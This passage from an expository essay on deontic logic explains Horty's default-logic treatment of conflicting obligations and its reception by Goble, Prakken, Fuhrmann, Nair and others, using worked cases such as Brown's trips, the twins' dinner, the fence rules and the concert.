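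In one of Goble's examples, an agent called Brown has equally weighty orders to go to Amsterdam, Barcelona and Cairo, but can carry out only one of the three. Brown also has orders to go to Dublin, which outweigh the Cairo orders and exclude them. Dublin can be combined with either Amsterdam or Barcelona. Intuitively, Brown ought to go to Dublin and then on to Amsterdam or Barcelona. But "Amsterdam or Barcelona" competes with Cairo and doesn't outweigh it, so it fails the test, even though Dublin already rules out Cairo.

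Horty's definitions handle this easily. Dublin defeats Cairo, which leaves three binding oughts and two maximal consistent subsets, {Dublin, Amsterdam} and {Dublin, Barcelona}.

| Brown ought to go to | Outweighs all competitors | Disjunctive account | Conflict account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin | yes | yes | yes |
| Amsterdam or Barcelona | no | yes | yes |
| Amsterdam | no | no | yes |
| Barcelona | no | no | yes |
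| Cairo | no | no | no |

The disjunctive account also gets the three-city case right. You can make any two of the visits but not all three, so each maximal consistent subset contains two, and you ought to make at least two. Goble thinks a defender of the disjunctive view should want this result, and sees little prospect of deriving it from the older definition.

Goble also shows that this definition fits badly with standard deontic logic. Closure for all things considered oughts requires a statement to weigh at least as much as any stronger statement that entails it. Agglomeration requires the stronger statement to weigh at least as much as the weaker one. Together, these requirements give "rescue the child" the same weight as "go to lunch", because each must weigh the same as "rescue the child or go to lunch".

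So philosophers who deny moral conflicts also needed a new logic to say what someone in the twins' case ought to do. Horty supplied one, although it was the conflict account that vindicated his earlier work.

### When two obligations combine

The disjunctive account keeps unrestricted agglomeration, because if every subset entails A and every subset entails B, then every subset entails both. The conflict account can't keep it. Restricting agglomeration to oughts that are possible together does not prevent explosion, as the argument about the kitten showed.

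A case with two sets of parents shows what else the rule has to take into account. In a simple version, a married couple have promised to spend the same holiday with his parents and with hers, who live far apart. Both promises are binding. Closure gives two further oughts:

1. They ought to visit his parents or burn down the house (because they ought to visit his parents).
2. They ought not to visit his parents (because they ought to visit hers, and cannot do both).

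These two are possible together, but combining them would oblige the couple to burn down the house.

On the conflict account, two oughts combine if all the prima facie oughts that support them can be fulfilled together. The first line above rests on the promise to his parents and the second on the promise to hers. Those promises conflict, so the two lines do not combine. Suppose the couple have also promised to telephone an aunt, which they can do from either house. Then they ought to visit his parents and telephone the aunt, and they also ought to visit hers and telephone the aunt.

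This works because if one set of contents entails A, another entails B, and the two sets are consistent together, then some maximal consistent subset includes both and entails A-and-B. In the army example, the demands of the law and the man's conscience are compatible, so the logic correctly concludes that he ought to perform alternative service.

The drawback is that, as with van Fraassen's scores, nobody can apply the rule by looking at ought statements alone. Nair later showed in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations* that this drawback is in a sense unavoidable, because no logic that allows conflicts without explosion can treat the army inference as valid if it also keeps closure, lets conclusions serve as premises for further steps, and never lets extra premises cancel a conclusion. Nair therefore treats the army inference as good reasoning but not as logically valid,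 and bases the account of such reasoning on a simplified form of Horty's conflict account.

### The case against moral conflicts

If both logics are coherent, an opponent of moral conflicts needs a reason to think that only the disjunctive one is about *ought*, and Horty considers several.

Brink concedes that the familiar argument from agglomeration and "ought implies can" may not persuade everyone, and offers others that he thinks are more secure. One of these uses just two principles. The first is that if you ought to do something, you ought not to do anything that would prevent it. The second is that you never both ought to do something and ought not to do it. Together they rule out your having both obligations to the twins, just as the argument without agglomeration did for Sartre's student.

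Horty replies that the principles restate the denial of moral conflicts. The first, which is compatible with the conflict account, turns any conflict into one of the form "ought" and "ought not". The second rules out conflicts of that form. Anyone who believes that you owe each twin a dinner will already have rejected the second principle, and will want to know why they shouldn't. That principle sounds very plausible on its own, but so does agglomeration, and people find both plausible largely because most of the obligations they think about don't conflict.

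Judith Jarvis Thomson appeals to a case instead of a principle. Someone owes a banana to each of two people and has only one banana. Thomson finds it wrong to say that this person ought to give a banana to the first and ought to give a banana to the second. The example is well chosen because the stakes are too low for anyone to be tempted to call it a tragedy. But the conflict account agrees that the person has no obligation to hand over two bananas, and concluding from this that one of the separate obligations does not exist requires assuming agglomeration again. Without that assumption, Thomson's argument rests on an intuition about the case. Others have the opposite intuition, since each of the two people can truthfully complain that they ought to have had a banana.

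Philippa Foot bases her argument on the meaning of "ought". In one of its senses, to say that you ought to do something is to say that the best reasons favour doing it. Nair explains why a definition like this excludes conflicts. If you ought to dine with each twin but cannot dine with both, the reasons for dining with the first would have to be both better and worse than the reasons for dining with the second.

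That follows only if "best" means "better than all the others". It can also mean "with nothing better", as when two runners tie for the best time of the day, and the word alone doesn't settle which reading is right. In an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked, several reasons can be best in the second sense. Both promises to the twins are, so Foot's definition then allows conflicts. Under the first reading, you have no obligation to either twin, and recovering the disjunction raises the same problem as it does for Brink's definition.

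### Forces and parking rules

Pietroski's more ambitious argument develops Ross's comparison between prima facie duties and physical forces. If someone pushes a ball north, it moves north, other things being equal. If someone else also pushes it east, other things are not equal, and it goes northeast. The law about pushes is still true, because it describes one factor and another factor explains the exception. Pietroski gives "people ought to keep their promises" the same status, and compares it with laws in biology. Natural selection makes a useful trait spread, other things being equal, but chance can make a rival trait spread instead.

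So far this fits well with Horty's approach, in which a default holds until something interferes. The two views differ on what happens when factors pull in opposite directions. A ball cannot move north and south at once, and a population cannot evolve in two opposite directions at once. Pietroski's example is Morty, who has promised to be at the station by three and finds an injured child on the way. According to Pietroski, saying that Morty actually ought to do both makes no more sense than saying that the population actually evolves both ways.

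Horty answers with the parking rules of a company called Acme. In a simple version, sales staff ought to park in the north lot under one rule, new employees ought to park in the south lot under another, and neither rule has priority. A new member of the sales staff with one car therefore ought to park in the north lot and ought to park in the south lot, and breaks a rule either way. The rules are badly drafted, but anybody can understand them and work out what they require. Acme could add a rule that either lot will do in such cases, which would leave the employee with only the disjunctive obligation to park in one lot or the other. Whether such a rule exists depends on Acme, not on the concept of obligation.

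The example shows a gap in the comparison. A car can't be in both lots, just as a ball can't move both ways, but that limits where the car can go, not where it ought to go. Pietroski recognizes this difference and says that moral principles explain which actions are obligatory, not how people behave. But if the argument against two obligations can't rely on the impossibility of moving two ways at once, it needs agglomeration and "ought implies can", and Pietroski uses both.

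Pietroski also defends agglomeration directly. Ordinary obligations conform to it (if you ought to bake a cake today and ought to deliver it tomorrow, you ought to do both), and this needs explaining. The conflict account can explain it. When the binding oughts are consistent, they form a single maximal consistent subset, and everything in it combines, so agglomeration holds in all the cases that make it seem like a law.

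Brink and Pietroski are partly motivated by a worry about moral truth. Bernard Williams had used moral conflicts to suggest that ought statements resemble desires, which can conflict without either being false. Brink and Pietroski try to block that argument by denying that conflicting all-things-considered oughts are both true. On the conflict account, both can be true without contradiction, so a defender of moral truth does not have to deny either one.

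Morality may well be unlike Acme, where the conflict comes from bad drafting. A utilitarian might hold, for example, that you ought to do something only if you do it in all of the best available outcomes. On that theory, the careless host owes dinner to one twin or the other rather than to both. But the theory is a claim about what morality requires, and it has to be defended as one. Horty concludes only that there is no logical or conceptual reason to exclude moral conflicts, though a substantive moral theory might exclude them.

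## How the proposal was received and revised, 1996 to 2026

Henry Prakken, a logician who works on legal reasoning, agreed with Horty that conflicting obligations call for a nonmonotonic logic, but in 1996 he argued against building a special one. In Horty's theory the defaults have plain conclusions like "he stays at home", and "ought" comes in only when someone reads obligations off the extensions. Prakken preferred to let the defaults of an existing nonmonotonic logic contain oughts, so that a promise licenses the conclusion "you ought to go to lunch". Schobbens (1996), in *Deontic reasoning*, reports that Prakken's comparison found "some inherent limitations" in Horty's method that the combined method avoids.

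Some conditional sentences have an ought in the condition, such as "If you ought to appear in court, your employer ought to give you the day off." Horty's imperatives do not allow an ought there.

Prakken kept standard deontic logic for the oughts themselves, including the principle that O(A) and O(not-A) are never both true. Sartre's student then has one default concluding that he ought to join and another concluding that he ought to stay. These conclusions contradict each other, so they belong to separate extensions. Each extension is consistent, so the student has no obligation to burn down the house. Agglomeration and closure work normally inside an extension, so the man in the army example ought to serve.

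A 1997 review of Prakken's *Two approaches to the formalisation of defeasible deontic reasoning* called it odd that a method for analysing dilemmas should keep the principle that excludes them. Prakken and Sergot defend the combination in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*. They think it allows for dilemmas while preserving the demand that a rational system of norms should not contain any.

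The reviewer has a point, though. The Tweety the penguin example gives us two contradictory extensions, at least one of which must be wrong. Someone who believes in moral conflicts thinks that the student has both obligations, not that there is a good argument for each. Prakken's version fits a judge who finds two clashing rules and must decide which applies.

Theories of reasons also differ in whether they state the ought explicitly. Daniel Bonevac points out that Horty's defaults leave it implicit, while a rival family of theories, which Bonevac helped to develop, includes it in the conclusion. Bonevac wants theories of this general type to allow for free choice, so that a reason to take the bus or the train is normally a reason to take the bus and also a reason to take the train. Horty's conflict account does not yield this, because "take the bus or the train" entails neither "take the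 bus" nor "take the train". Adding free choice as a strict rule would produce absurd results, because closure under entailment leads from "take the bus" to "take the bus or burn down the house", and free choice would lead from there to "burn down the house".

### Exceptions and violations

*Cancelling and Overshadowing* (van der Torre and Tan, 1995) distinguishes two types of defeasibility, corresponding to two ways an obligation can stop guiding action. An exception cancels the obligation, so that it no longer applies, whereas a violation only overshadows it, leaving it, in van der Torre's words, "still in force".

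Prakken and Sergot illustrate the difference with the rules for a holiday cottage:

1. Owners must not have a fence.
2. An owner who has one anyway must have a white one.
3. Owners by the sea are allowed a fence.

An owner by the sea who puts up a fence has done nothing wrong, because rule 3 makes an exception. An inland owner who puts up a white fence has followed rule 2 but has still broken rule 1, and must pay any fine for breaking it.

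Horty's theory of the 1990s gets the inland owner wrong. Rule 1 has no condition, rule 2 has one, and "there is no fence" contradicts "there is a white fence". By the specificity test, rule 2 therefore overrides rule 1, just as the asparagus rule overrides the ban on eating with your fingers, and the owner seems to owe nothing. Rewording rule 2 so that it concerns only the colour would stop the overriding, but it still wouldn't follow that there ought to be no fence, because every extension contains the fact that there is one. (Rule 3 is a permission, and the theory has no imperatives of that kind.)

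The 2003 theory does better because one ought defeats another only if it is more important, and the theory doesn't require ranking the colour of a fence above its absence. The ban remains binding, which gives the authorities a basis for the fine. "There is no fence" is still not something that ought to be the case all things considered, because the facts now rule it out.

In Prakken's version the violated ought still holds without any special provision, because "there ought to be no fence" is consistent with there being a fence. But this causes a different problem, which Prakken and Sergot themselves noticed and called the "pragmatic oddity". Suppose that you ought to keep your promise, that you ought to apologize if you don't, and that you haven't kept it. Both oughts hold, so by agglomeration you ought to keep your promise and apologize for not keeping it. Their remedy is to make the second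 ought relative to a context in which the broken promise is settled, so that the two oughts belong to different points of view and do not combine.

### Should the facts be obligatory?

André Fuhrmann argued in 2017 that Horty's approach works only for the simplest default theories and fails for conditional obligations. One of his objections was that the facts in an extension, such as the blow that calls for an apology, count as things that ought to be. Hansen had thought this tolerable on a suitable reading of "ought", but Fuhrmann did not. Fuhrmann assumed that a consequence relation must be *reflexive*, meaning that every premise is among its own consequences.

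Fuhrmann records in a note that a referee suggested avoiding this problem by giving up reflexivity and keeping the factual assumptions out of the extensions. The facts would still trigger imperatives and rule out impossible combinations, but they would no longer count as things that ought to be. Giving up reflexivity seems a small loss, since nobody wants "given A, A ought to be" as a law about obligations.

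This solution has another problem. Suppose you ought to get to the hospital, and the only open road goes through a tunnel. Then you ought to take the tunnel, but "you get to the hospital" entails "you take the tunnel" only given the fact about the road. One would have to separate facts that limit what is possible, which can help derive new oughts, from facts that merely describe the situation. That seems feasible, but it would add to Horty's theory, and someone would have to say how to tell the two kinds of fact apart.

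Input/output logic avoids the problem from the start. It treats norms as rules that turn an input (the circumstances) into an output (what ought to be), and in its basic forms the output need not include the input. Gabbay, Horty and colleagues gave it a chapter in their *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013). Logicians writing in 2026 still group it with Horty's default logic as leading "norm-based" systems, which derive obligations from an explicit list of norms. The other main family of deontic logics ranks possible worlds from better to worse.

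Fuhrmann himself preferred to combine default reasoning with ordinary deontic operators, much as Prakken had proposed. He represents Chisholm's example of the man and his neighbours in a theory with a single extension, so no obligation has to defeat another. In a simple theory of this kind, the man who stays at home still ought to go and also ought not to tell them he is coming. But by agglomeration it then follows that he ought to go without telling them, which is the pragmatic oddity again.

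### Reasoning from oughts to oughts

Other writers found Horty's constructions more useful. In the same handbook, Goble sets conditions for anyone who allows conflicts among prima facie oughts but not among all things considered oughts. All things considered oughts must obey agglomeration, closure and the other standard principles, and an agent in an irresolvable conflict must still be required to do one thing or the other. Several natural definitions fail these conditions, but Horty's disjunctive account meets them all.

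Nair builds on the conflict account instead, to explain how people reason when they know what they ought to do but not why. His rule is to reason as if you had a good reason for each thing you ought to do according to your *premises*. In the army example, the man reasons as if he had one reason to fight or serve and another not to fight. These reasons are compatible, so some maximal consistent subset contains both, and he may conclude that he ought to serve.

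From the premises O(A) and O(not-A), you can conclude O(A or B), since A entails "A or B". But "A or B" is only a conclusion, so it doesn't count as something you have a separate reason for, and you can't combine it with not-A to reach B. You could if O(A or B) were a premise. Nair compares premises to the goals of a plan and conclusions to steps towards them.

This gives up a principle called *cut*, which lets you use a conclusion as a further premise. The slightly uncomfortable result is that two people who accept exactly the same ought statements can be entitled to infer different things, because one started with a statement that the other derived. But the two may well differ in what supports their beliefs, and van Fraassen's scores already showed that the sources of oughts matter as well as the oughts themselves.

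### When a defeated ought still defeats

The 2003 definition of a binding ought has a flaw that shows up with just three oughts. In order of increasing importance:

1. You have promised a friend to go to a concert tonight.
2. Your boss tells you to skip the concert and finish a report.
3. A court forbids you to work on the report.

In symbols, the promise requires A, the boss's order requires not-A and B, and the court's order requires not-B. The facts trigger all three. The boss's order defeats the promise because it conflicts with the promise and is more important. The court's order defeats the boss's order in the same way, so only the court's order is binding. Going to the concert would be compatible with obeying the court, but you have no obligation to go, because the boss's order still defeats your promise even though it no longer binds you.

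Horty took up the general question of how a ranking should control what defaults yield in *Defaults with priorities* (2007), and then in the 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, sets out the basic version of the later theory. It starts from a *scenario*, which is any selection of the available defaults, and asks three things about each default:

- It is *triggered* if the facts and the conclusions of the scenario's defaults together entail its premise.
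- It is *conflicted* if they entail the negation of its conclusion.
- It is *defeated* if a higher-ranked triggered default has a conclusion that contradicts its own.

A scenario is *stable* if it contains exactly the defaults that are triggered but neither conflicted nor defeated. Each stable scenario has an extension, made up of the facts, the scenario's conclusions and everything that follows from them. As before, one can say that something ought to be if it is in some extension, or only if it is in all of them. (Horty's official definition is slightly stricter. Without some such restriction, a default from A to A could support itself.)

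Unlike in the earlier theories, defaults can now form chains, since the conclusions of some can trigger others. Chisholm's man therefore ought to go and ought to tell his neighbours, even before it is settled whether he will go. The theory thus agrees with the defenders of deontic detachment, and it implies that the employee who ought to invent something also ought to apply for her bonus.

In the concert example, however, the basic version gives the same answer as the 2003 paper, because a default only has to be triggered to defeat another, and the boss's order is triggered. The basic version also has trouble when several defaults jointly exclude another. If you have time for only two of the three cities you promised to visit, and the third promise ranks below the others, a scenario with the first and third cities is still stable, although you could have kept the two more important promises.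 Nair notes that the clause on defeat is not fully adequate when defaults work together, and refers readers to the book's eighth chapter.

Horty's more careful test compares sets of defaults. Roughly, a set of triggered defaults defeats a weaker default only if you could add the set to the scenario, dropping only defaults that rank below those you add, and get a consistent result that contradicts the weaker default. In the scenario with the concert and the court's order, adding the boss's order would require dropping the court's, which ranks higher, so the boss's order defeats nothing and you ought to go to the concert. The test also solves the problem of the three cities. In the scenario with the first and third promises, you can drop the third to make room for the second, so the third is defeated.

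Logicians call it *reinstatement* when a conclusion returns because its defeater has itself been defeated, and they disagree about when this should happen. Richmond Thomason, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that reinstatement has consequences for scepticism. A sceptic who ignores every default below some level of confidence may have to accept conclusions that a less cautious person rejects, because the ignored defaults would have blocked them.

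A ranking can also leave a theory with no stable scenario. Suppose one rule requires you to put your name on a list, and a more important rule requires anyone on the list to stay off it. If a scenario leaves out the first rule, nothing defeats that rule, so it belongs in the scenario. Including it triggers the second rule, which defeats it. The theory therefore has no extensions, so every statement is trivially in *every* extension, though none is in *some* extension. On the disjunctive reading, deontic explosion would return unless one adds a special provision for such cases.

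### Reasons about reasons

The book also lets defaults determine the ranking. Nair gives the example of choosing a school for your son. School 1 is cheaper and School 2 offers a better education. By default, you give cost priority over education, but you may also have promised your partner to put education first.

| What you accept | Conflict account | Disjunctive account |
|---|---|---|
| Cost has priority | School 1 | School 1 |
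| Cost has priority, but you promised to put education first | School 1, and School 2 | School 1 or School 2 |
| The same, and the promise outranks your initial view | School 2 | School 2 |

To find the stable scenarios, one works out the ranking that each scenario's own defaults support and checks whether the scenario is stable under that ranking. In the second row, two rankings pass this check. The third row adds a default about which of the two ranking defaults is more important, and only one ranking passes.

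Some considerations remove a reason instead of outweighing it. If you have borrowed a book, you normally have a reason to return it to the lender, but you may have no such reason if you discover that the lender stole it from a library. Horty's framework can handle this with a threshold, so that a default ranked below it provides no reason, or with a label that excludes a default.

These additions bear on *particularism*, the view that no general principles determine what we ought to do. Particularists such as Jonathan Dancy argue for it from cases like the stolen book, where a consideration loses its force or even counts the other way. Horty's theory produces such shifts from a fixed set of defaults. Nair thinks this undermines one argument for particularism but does not refute the view. A default might describe a standing moral relation between a promise and keeping it, or it might record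 only the conditions under which the promise would be a reason to keep it. The logic works equally well on either reading, and a particularist could accept the second while denying that standing moral relations exist.

Linguists can also use Horty's default logic. Standard theories of words like "ought" rank possibilities by a set of statements that describe what is desirable. Following Horty's book, Cariani's *Default Premise Semantics* replaces this ranking with one based on defaults. One application is to sentences like "if you want to catch the early ferry, you ought to take a taxi", which other theories explain only by making special assumptions about desire or positing a second, hidden "ought".

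### From a list of defaults to an agent

Thomason praised the book for bringing new clarity to the philosophical debate. His best example is Horty's criticism of Brink, whose definition fails in certain cases. Thomason thinks this failure would have been nearly impossible to see without a formal model to compare the definition with. That seems a bit strong, since Goble found similar failures by working through examples, though he was also using formal definitions.

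Researchers in machine ethics have considered Horty's default logic as a possible basis for moral reasoning in AI systems. Some gaps in the theory matter more once a person or a machine has to act on it. One is that a ranking of single defaults does not let reasons add up. If a promise outranks each of your reasons for staying at home, it defeats them all, however many there are. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty 2014) treats this accumulation of reasons as a topic separate from priorities.

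Thomason also asks where the defaults come from. Legislators can write rules down, but an individual has to learn them, and a default is not just a high probability. When someone who has learned that birds fly meets one that doesn't, the bird could be an exception or a sign that the rule is wrong. Thomason doubts that anyone has a good account of how to tell which.

Then the agent has to turn its oughts into a plan. Several coherent plans may be available, much as a default theory may have several extensions. The agent can't adopt only what they have in common. A plan to take the night train and a plan to fly in the morning may both include packing a bag, but that alone won't get the agent to the destination. Picking a plan at random is no better when one is clearly preferable. Thomason concludes that neither the sceptical nor the credulous policy is right for this choice.
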